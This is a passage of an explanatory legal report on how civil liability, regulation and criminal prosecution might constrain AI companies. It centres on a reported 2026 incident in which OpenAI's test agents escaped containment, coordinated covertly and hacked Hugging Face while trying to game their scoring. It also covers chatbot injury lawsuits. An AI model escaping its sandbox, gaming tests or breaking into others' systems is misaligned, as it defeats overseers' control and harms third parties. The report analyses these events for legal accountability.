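# Company liability and executive prosecution as constraints on AI progress

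## What are the two kinds of liability?

Liability is legal responsibility for harm or wrongdoing. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone, damages property or breaks a rule, the law can respond in two broad ways. Courts and public authorities can make the company pay damages or fines, or order it to change its conduct. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, including charges against executives personally. Either threat might change how fast companies develop AI, when they release it and which safeguards they build in. Lawyers and AI researchers disagree about which matters more, partly because the terms are loose. "Liability" covers at least six different things, and a prosecution need not involve an executive.

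### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its AI models could attack software. The models ran as agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. OpenAI had built the test environment to keep the agents off the internet, and had left out some of the safeguards it applies to its released products. The agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. No human had directed them to do this. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the activity.

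Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six unpaid days at OpenAI going through the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate when they should have been working in isolation. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had received impossible tasks and were trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked. The investigators looked mostly at the week of 7 to 13 July and did not try to confirm OpenAI's own report.

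The damage was modest for an operation of that size. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the models also accessed four accounts on four other online services.

Hugging Face did not sue. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, but after OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Delangue asked OpenAI for the agents' complete records and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, though the two companies worked together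 on repairs. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, calls the decision not to sue rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry, and adds that outsiders cannot tell whether Hugging Face recovered its losses privately.

The criminal side stalled for a different reason. Under the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised, and no employee had ordered it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read something like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that he would not look to the Act as it stands. Elimu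 Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, saw more room for a case, because after several such episodes a company can hardly claim not to know what its agents might do. No prosecutor had filed charges by mid-October, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*.

Outsiders went to civil court instead. A public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), and California's attorney general followed on 16 November.

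### Six forms of liability

Most claims over AI harm belong to tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured party can sue for money or a court order. The ordinary case is negligence, in which a person or company pays for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example in which a company's researchers, testing a powerful model, prompt it to write a computer worm that escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. The company may have to pay because its precautions were inadequate.

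Hugging Face would have had plenty of evidence for a negligence claim. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent getting forbidden internet access, and the company did not run its monitoring of the models' written reasoning on these tests. OpenAI concedes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI could have argued in its defence that it had tested the environment beforehand and that the agents got through by combining flaws nobody knew about. A jury would have had to decide whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

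Under strict liability the jury would not consider that question, because the defendant pays however careful it was. Courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas or keeping wild animals. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, used an animal comparison in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), saying that someone who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked must answer for what the tiger does. His example describes negligence, because it blames the owner for leaving the cage unlocked. Under strict liability the owner would pay even if the cage had an excellent lock. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whose argument Slabe summarises, wants courts to apply strict liability to the development of the most advanced AI.

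Product liability is the set of rules that make makers and sellers pay for harm from defective products, such as a car with bad brakes. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider it a mixture, varying by state, of rules that depend on how careful the company was and rules that do not, though people often describe it as strict. A plaintiff can plead several legal theories at once. In her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), a woman suing as Jane Doe brings both negligence claims and strict product liability claims against OpenAI, the latter for defective design and failure to warn, alleging that OpenAI built its GPT-4o model "to never say no". Product liability would have suited Hugging Face badly because OpenAI had not sold or released the research model to anyone.

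Regulatory enforcement means fines, recalls, licence suspensions and orders that a public authority imposes or asks a court to impose. It does not require the victim to sue. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public, and cites the company's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

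The state wants the surrender of profits and, as Xinhua reported, $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each proven violation. It also wants court orders, which may matter more than the money. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Counting one for each of 80 incidents would give $400,000, a small amount for a company of OpenAI's size, while counting one for each customer misled could give an enormous sum.

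Corporate crime is an offence by the company itself. A court can fine a company, put it on probation and order it to reform, but cannot imprison it. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 over its failure to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. Slabe explains that prosecutors in the United States can generally attribute an employee's crime to the employer when the employee acted within the scope of the job and for the company's benefit, while under English law the offender generally has to be a senior manager. Britain has also created failure-to-prevent offences, which a company commits when wrongdoing occurs and it cannot show that it took reasonable precautions.

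Individual criminal liability falls on a person, who may go to prison. The prosecution must usually prove mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness, but some offences require less. Under the Australian workplace manslaughter laws that Slabe worked on, an officer faces up to 25 years in prison when negligence causes a death at work, and the employer faces fines in the tens of millions. Both the officer and the employer can be prosecuted over the same death.

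The table gives the usual position in the United States and England. Details differ between jurisdictions, above all in the last column.

| Form | Who brings the case | What they must prove | Standard of proof | Who bears the penalty | Can someone else pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The injured person or business | Lack of reasonable care, which caused the harm | More likely than not | The careless company or person; employers usually answer for employees | Insurance usually covers it |
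| Strict liability | The injured person or business | The defendant's dangerous activity caused the harm | More likely than not | Whoever carries on the activity | Insurance can cover it, if an insurer will take the risk |
| Product liability | The injured user or bystander | A defect in the product caused the harm | More likely than not | The maker, and often the seller | Insurance usually covers it; prices can pass on the cost |
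| Regulatory enforcement | An agency or attorney general | Breach of a statute or rule, often without any injury | Usually more likely than not | Mostly the company, sometimes its officers | Often no insurance for penalties; shareholders or customers bear the cost |
| Corporate crime | A public prosecutor | A crime attributable to the company, or a failure to prevent one | Beyond reasonable doubt, though the company may have to prove its own precautions | The company | Generally no insurance for fines; shareholders bear them |
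| Individual crime | A public prosecutor | The person's own act and guilty mind, or for some offences only power to prevent the violation | Beyond reasonable doubt | The person | Never for prison; a company may sometimes repay legal costs and even fines |

The last column matters because liability works partly by deterrence, and a penalty deters people less when someone else will pay it. Insurance still leaves some incentive to be careful, because an insurer can charge a careless company higher premiums every year, even if nobody ever sues it.

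Several companies may also share the damages owed for one incident. The developer builds a model, and the deployer uses it in a product or service. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* also names cloud providers and the user who set the task as possible defendants. In July's Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was both developer and deployer, which makes it simpler than many future cases will be.

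### Three comparisons that people run together

Liability can be civil or criminal, and it can fall on a company or a person. The common phrase "sue the company or jail the boss" changes both at once. Separating these distinctions changes what we can conclude from the evidence. Even if large criminal fines on companies turn out to achieve little, executives might still respond strongly to the threat of prison. And if executives do respond to personal risk, the risk might not need to be criminal, since a plaintiff can sue a director or chief executive for money. Jane Doe's suit, for example, names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant alongside the company.

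Civil and criminal law overlap more than they seem to. Slabe argues that damages "only move money between two parties", whereas a conviction publicly condemns the conduct and lets a court order a model's withdrawal or supervise a company's reforms. He is right about condemnation, but he underestimates what civil courts can order. California is asking a civil court for binding changes to OpenAI's practices without charging anyone with a crime. Civil courts can also award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish the defendant. The September suit against OpenAI is a civil case, but it relies on California's computer crime law, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes. It also relies on a new state law that stops defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. If the plaintiffs win, OpenAI will be liable for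 breaching a criminal statute but will not have been convicted of a crime.

Damages come after harm, whereas a safety rule, such as a required test or a licence, applies beforehand, and an authority can punish a company for breaking it even if nobody gets hurt. Either civil penalties or prosecutions can back such a rule. TD Bank committed this kind of offence, since its crime was the inadequate programme itself. American AI rules still leave a lot out. California, New York and Illinois make developers report "critical safety incidents", but *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, puts the threshold at more than 50 deaths or injuries, $1 billion in damage, or deception that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI probably had no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in under these laws.

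Rules made in advance also affect later lawsuits. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, while compliance helps a defendant but does not guarantee a win. They would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, partly because no company can pay damages that exceed its total assets.

### Pace and direction

A legal threat can affect both the pace of AI progress, meaning how fast companies develop and release AI, and its direction, meaning which products, safeguards and uses they choose. Companies may slow their research, or finish a model on schedule but release it later, which affects the pace. They may also keep to their timetable but forbid some uses, such as medical advice, or build a safer product, which affects the direction. Any of these responses can occur without the others.

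OpenAI's response to the July incident involved both. It paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scored attempts) on its latest models intended for release. At the end of August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, and OpenAI acknowledged significant cost and delays to its research. Staff who receive the most severe alerts about a model's behaviour must also now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

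OpenAI announced on 19 August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" (summarised in MLex, 2026). No court had ordered it to do so, and the first of the two lawsuits came almost six weeks later. The company cited cybersecurity risk, including early evidence that a forthcoming model might cross a danger threshold the company had set. Fear of legal trouble may also have played a part. By 24 August fifteen states had demanded records and tighter controls, and Alabama had issued a subpoena. The timing doesn't show how much each possible motive mattered.

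Liability can deter companies from releasing models that would benefit society overall, as well as harmful ones. Suppose a model would bring society benefits worth 10, of which its maker keeps 2 as profit, and would cause harm worth 3. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would lose 1 by releasing the model, so it would hold the model back and society would miss a net gain of 7. If the harm were instead 12 and the company paid for none of it, it would release the model for its profit of 2 and leave society 2 worse off. Van der Merwe and colleagues think strict liability carries more risk than negligence of blocking beneficial models.

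Negligence liability also creates a bad incentive. A company that investigates its model's dangers and writes them down may be creating evidence for a future plaintiff, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer a less thorough investigation.

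## What can AI companies be made to pay for?

Most injury claims against AI companies so far concern chatbots. One of the earliest shows which arguments a court will hear. Megan Garcia's teenage son, Sewell, became attached to a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities, and took his own life. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google, where the technology began. On 21 May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy. Garcia would still have had to prove her claims to a jury, but the companies settled first.

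### Duty and defect

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must first show that the company owed a duty of reasonable care to the person who was hurt. The judge in Garcia's case dealt with this briefly, finding that by releasing the app the companies had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critique of the ruling, law professor Goldman (2025) expected a longer dispute over duty once the evidence came in.

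Duty is harder to establish when the victim never used the product. A shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 killed two people and seriously injured five. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026 because the accused gunman, a student, had used ChatGPT. He had asked it when the student union was busiest, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Joshi argues that OpenAI should have built the chatbot to alert someone when the police might need to investigate.

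OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the man planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). American courts do not usually make people protect strangers from someone else's crime, but they make exceptions for certain relationships. Since a 1976 decision, for instance, therapists in California have had to take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient threatens. A chatbot company resembles a therapist in some ways (it receives confidences and can review them) and a reference library in others. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that ChatGPT acted like a library, giving neutral information in reply to questions with no obvious murderous purpose. If the full conversations confirm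 this, OpenAI should win on foreseeability even if the court recognises a duty.

Product liability avoids some of the argument over whether the company was careless, but the plaintiff must show that a chatbot is a product. Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. The judge in Garcia's case treated Character.AI as a product where the complaint concerned features such as the lack of age checks, but not where it concerned the ideas the characters expressed. Goldman calls this distinction "completely nonsensical", because nobody can discuss what is wrong with the app without discussing what it tells people. He has a point about Sewell's case, in which most of the alleged harm came from the content of the conversations. The distinction works better for a missing age check, which a court can assess without reading the conversations.

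Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles County Superior Court had reached the opposite conclusion about social media. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), she held that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims continue. Her ruling does not bind other trial judges in California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are pending. If they followed it, those suits could still proceed on negligence claims, but the plaintiffs would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

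A plaintiff who gets past this step must identify a defect. One test is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that Adam Raine's parents rely partly on this test in their case over the death of their 16-year-old son, who died by suicide after long exchanges with ChatGPT. The main alternative weighs the design's risks against its benefits, and often requires the plaintiff to describe a safer design that the company could reasonably have used. A better set of model weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, is much harder to describe than a stronger bolt, because retraining a model to remove one bad answer changes many other answers too. Plaintiffs can more easily propose changes around the model, such as age checks, alerts to parents or a rule that ends certain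 conversations. Those changes would affect the direction of AI products more than the pace of model development.

The other common claim is failure to warn. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers, and the judge accepted this as enough for now. Warnings are cheap, and they have already helped OpenAI win a case. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued for defamation after ChatGPT produced false statements about him. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because its disclaimers meant no reasonable reader would take the output as fact. The court also treated the company's work on reducing such errors as evidence against negligence, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm's survey of the cases. A notice that answers may be inaccurate would protect a company much less if its chatbot had encouraged a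 suicidal teenager.

Liability can also extend to a product's suppliers. The Florida judge let Garcia argue that Google made a component of the app, because it had allegedly helped build the model and integrate it into the app. Goldman worries that developers could then face strict liability for products that others build on their models, and would respond by keeping the models for their own services. That would leave a few large companies in control of more of the market.

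### Causation and damages

The plaintiff must next show that the company's conduct caused the harm. This means showing that the harm would not have happened without that conduct, and that the connection between the two is close enough for the law to recognise. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to find a close enough connection when the harm came about through someone's deliberate act, such as suicide or murder. They are more willing to find one when that act was the very danger the defendant should have guarded against.

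OpenAI argues in the Raine case that ChatGPT did not cause the boy's death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). That history helps OpenAI. The referrals both help and hurt it, because detecting the danger so often gave the company ample notice, and the conversations continued.

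Plaintiffs' lawyers have since brought cases in which the victim's history offers less of an alternative explanation for the death. In October 2026 the family of Mathias Habib, who was 15, sued OpenAI over his suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, stresses that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause. Another suit, described in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, concerns a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. If she followed the schedule, her own action does little to break the chain of causation, because the schedule was meant to be followed.

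Companies may rarely be able to blame a user for harm caused by an autonomous agent. Nobody at Hugging Face or OpenAI chose to carry out July's break-in, so OpenAI could not have blamed a user. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts may not need to look inside the model to find fault. If a self-driving car runs a red light, she argued, a court can reasonably infer fault from that fact alone. The inference is less obvious when software exploited a combination of unknown flaws, but the company would at least have to explain what happened.

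Finally, a successful plaintiff can recover damages for medical costs, lost income and, in some states, grief, and a jury may add punitive damages. American courts are more cautious about compensating emotional harm without physical injury, or financial losses without damage to a person or property. These limits matter for AI because many of its failures cause no physical injury or property damage. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, whom Tech Justice Law also represents, say that months of conversation with ChatGPT left them with psychosis from which they are now recovering. A business that spends a week cleaning up after an AI agent has a financial loss instead, and may do better suing under a hacking statute that expressly allows it to recover those costs.

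### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is one of two defences that could end a case regardless of the evidence of harm. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of somebody else's content, so it protects Facebook when a user posts a libel. A chatbot's reply is harder to describe as somebody else's content because the company's own model generates it, even though the model learned from other people's writing and responds to a user's prompt.

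Quinn Emanuel found that courts had mostly allowed chatbot cases to continue without discussing Section 230, because the plaintiffs complained about the system's design and not about publication. That record is less definite than Stan (2026) suggests in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, which reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. Judges have come closer to the question in cases about social media companies that use AI. A federal court in California held in 2024 that X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts, but two rulings against Meta suggest that a platform may lose it when its AI tools write or improve advertisements (Crowell, *The Pipe Not the Posts*). Baran, Kim and Halberstadter think the more recent Meta ruling, from March 2026, could matter widely if other judges also treat AI-written advertisements as the platform's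 own work. On that reasoning, a chatbot developer would have even less protection than Meta, since it supplies nearly everything the user reads.

The First Amendment may prove a better defense. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. The judge accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". Payne (2025), in *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, likewise described the argument as rejected "at least for now". FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, objects in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that courts have barred similar claims against other media for decades, and that the judge gave the question only a cursory analysis. Goldman finds it absurd to deny that strings of words are speech, and points to an Illinois ruling that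 rejected claims about the video game Roblox on free-speech grounds.

Both critics are probably right that the output will count as speech for some purposes. A company might still have to pay for it, since the law already punishes fraud and some other harmful speech. But plaintiffs face a difficulty, because a court that protects filmmakers and musicians from liability for a viewer's or listener's suicide would need a reason to treat a chatbot company differently. One possible reason is that a chatbot, unlike a film, responds to the individual user and can remember what he said last week.

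OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defense in the Florida State University case too. Joshi answered in October that the amendment cannot shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No ruling on OpenAI's motion has emerged.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. By settling, the companies avoided an appeal that might have produced binding law. The ruling in Garcia's case therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary view, which other judges can adopt or ignore.

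OpenAI faces most of the litigation. Stan counted more than 20 suits against it by June 2026. In February, a San Francisco court grouped twelve of them as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), so one judge can manage the evidence and legal arguments while each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. Microsoft is also a defendant.

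A federal court in the same city has a related case over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his 83-year-old mother after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. OpenAI asked the judge to halt or dismiss the suit because a similar case was under way in state court. The judge refused in April, Courthouse News reported, without deciding whether OpenAI was at fault. In Florida, a second plaintiff, Elizabeth Mall, sued in July over the university shooting, and her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* names Sam Altman personally.

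None of the death or injury suits against OpenAI appears to have reached a jury verdict or a ruling on the merits.

Plaintiffs who get past a company's motion to dismiss can demand its internal documents, and this hurdle can be low. The activist Robby Starbuck alleged that Google had deliberately built bias against him into its AI, a theory he said he had learned from the chatbot. In July, a Delaware judge called the theory sensational but would not reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence (Claims Journal, 2026). A company facing twenty such document searches has a reason to settle even if it expects to win at trial.

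State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida on 1 June 2026. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman alongside the OpenAI companies. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits, each in their own state's courts. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI promised safety, especially to parents, while selling a harmful product. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a claim over the testing of autonomous agents, in response to July's incident.

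These suits avoid several of the obstacles the families face. A company's claims about its own product are its own content, so Section 230 offers little protection, and the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. A state seeking penalties for deception also does not usually have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. OpenAI can still argue that its statements were true, or too vague to mislead anybody. The attorneys general have recent experience with this kind of case, having reached a large settlement with Meta in August over teenagers' use of social media.

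### Negligence, strict liability and Congress

Plaintiffs who bring strict liability claims usually still have to prove a defect. The Garcia and Raine suits would not make a company pay simply because its AI did damage. To win on that basis, the plaintiffs would need the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to apply that rule to AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while the industry has few settled standards. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as he says it has in computer security.

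The legal test supports his prediction for chatbots. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, reserves strict liability for activities that stay highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that are not in common use. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so a court could hardly call them uncommon. Training and testing an agent built to attack software fits the test better, because only a few companies do it and July's incident suggests that containment can fail at a well-funded laboratory. But OpenAI had made avoidable mistakes, such as not running its monitoring, and a judge who can find negligence has little need to create a new category of strict liability.

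Paul Ohm, the Georgetown professor who testified at the Senate hearing on agents, wants Congress to impose strict liability by statute. The case for it is strongest where outsiders cannot judge what precautions were reasonable. A victim of a runaway agent does not know how the company contained it, and the only people with relevant experience may work for the company or its competitors. The main objection is still that strict liability could remove useful products along with dangerous ones. The objection that careful and reckless companies would pay alike is weaker, because a careful company would have fewer accidents to pay for.

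Congress is considering several less ambitious proposals. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) from Hawley's office. That would settle the question that divided the judges in Florida and Los Angeles. The bill makes developers liable for failing to exercise reasonable care, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, so it is at least partly a negligence rule, despite Hawley's comparison with a defective toy car. It also covers mental anguish and emotional distress, where existing law is cautious. Reason objects that developers would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping their tools" at the expense of America's lead in AI. Supporters would presumably see some of that delay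 as part of the bill's purpose.

Two newer proposals deal with agents. On 1 October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Its civil part would help a victim such as Hugging Face, which would otherwise have to fit an agent's conduct into laws written for human intruders. Six days later, Representative Lori Trahan released the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (first reported by Wu, 2026, in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Trahan's text was only a draft (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

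None of the three is law, and any that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, though members can reintroduce them. Hawley is also at odds with much of his party and the White House on AI regulation, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt existing law covers rogue agents. Relying on lawsuits gives Congress more reason to clarify who can sue, because otherwise the first victims will have to pay for years of litigation to find out.

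### The European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, and member states must put its rules into national law by that date. Axios expects the directive to make it easier to get compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

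Liability under the directive is strict, but the injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take into account any ability it has to keep learning after release. Damage includes death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of personal data or property not used exclusively for professional purposes. AI-induced psychosis would therefore count as damage, but the person would still have to prove that a defect in the product caused it.

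Two features respond to the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside a complex system. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. American plaintiffs have long had such powers, but in much of Europe they are new. The directive also lets courts presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove:

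| What the claimant shows | What the court then presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes | The defect caused the harm |
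| Proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence. It also has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence. AI developers may struggle to use it, even though they often say that they cannot fully predict their models. They also publish long lists of ways those models might misbehave, and a company cannot easily call a danger undiscoverable after describing it in its own safety report.

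The directive has large gaps. Only individuals can claim under it, so Hugging Face, a company, could not have used it. It excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also covers only products that have been put on the market or into service, which would probably exclude OpenAI's unreleased research model.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made ordinary fault-based claims easier. Courts could have presumed in some cases that a company's breach of duty had led to the AI system's harmful output, and claimants would have gained access to evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so later that year. Businesses and other claimants outside the product rules must now rely on national law,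 which differs across the EU's 27 countries.

Public penalties come from a separate law, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The fines do not go to victims. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as this month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, neither Europe's new liability rules nor its largest AI fines apply to testing, the stage at which the July incident occurred, although ordinary American negligence law does.

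### The sums beside the revenue

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. That is roughly $137 million a day. The table compares some actual and possible payments with this revenue. The figure for injury verdicts is an illustration, because no jury has yet set one.

| Payment | Amount | Equivalent in OpenAI's revenue |
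|---|---|---|
| California's penalties, if the court counts 80 violations for each of two defendants | $400,000 | 4 minutes |
| Twenty injury verdicts of $10 million each | $200 million | A day and a half |
| Social media verdicts, by Stan's count | $375 million | Just under 3 days |
| Maximum AI Act fine on turnover of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

The last figure is too high for a fine imposed today, because the Act bases the maximum on turnover in the previous financial year. OpenAI took in roughly $13 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $400 million.

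Revenue also overstates OpenAI's ability to pay. The Next Web reported that the company made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it would have to pay any large judgment with investors' money. Even so, losing twenty injury cases would cost it less than 2% of that quarterly loss. The larger effect would be that thousands of other possible claimants would learn what a case is worth. A thousand verdicts of $10 million each would equal that quarter's revenue.

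Liability has already become expensive when a court could multiply a modest sum by a large number of claims. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That was about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, at a time when Anthropic's revenue was running at about $5 billion a year. Wrongful-death claims are harder to multiply because each family has to prove its own case. Consumer-protection penalties can be multiplied, which is why Stan puts Florida's potential claim in the billions.

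## When can an AI executive be prosecuted?

An AI executive who lies to federal investigators or deliberately helps customers commit crimes can already go to prison like anyone else. An executive who approves a risky test that ends in a break-in probably cannot, at least in the United States. Most crimes require both a forbidden act and mens rea, a guilty state of mind. In July's incident, nobody at OpenAI broke in or told the agents to. The agents did it themselves, and courts do not recognise a state of mind in software.

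### An executive who takes a chance

Suppose a vice-president at an AI company must approve a test of how well a new model attacks software. In a memo attached to the plan, she reads a warning that an agent escaped from a similar test environment two months earlier. She decides the risk is worth taking because a competitor is close behind, and she approves the test. Agents in the test then escape and copy data from another company's servers.

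The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not cover what the vice-president did. One of its offences covers reckless damage, but the prosecution must first prove that the defendant intentionally entered a computer without permission, and she was only reckless about the entry. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju, who thinks companies can no longer plead ignorance of what agents do, could use the memo to show what she knew. But knowing that something might happen is not the same as intending it. Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge through wilful blindness, which means that the defendant deliberately avoided learning the facts, but she did not do that.

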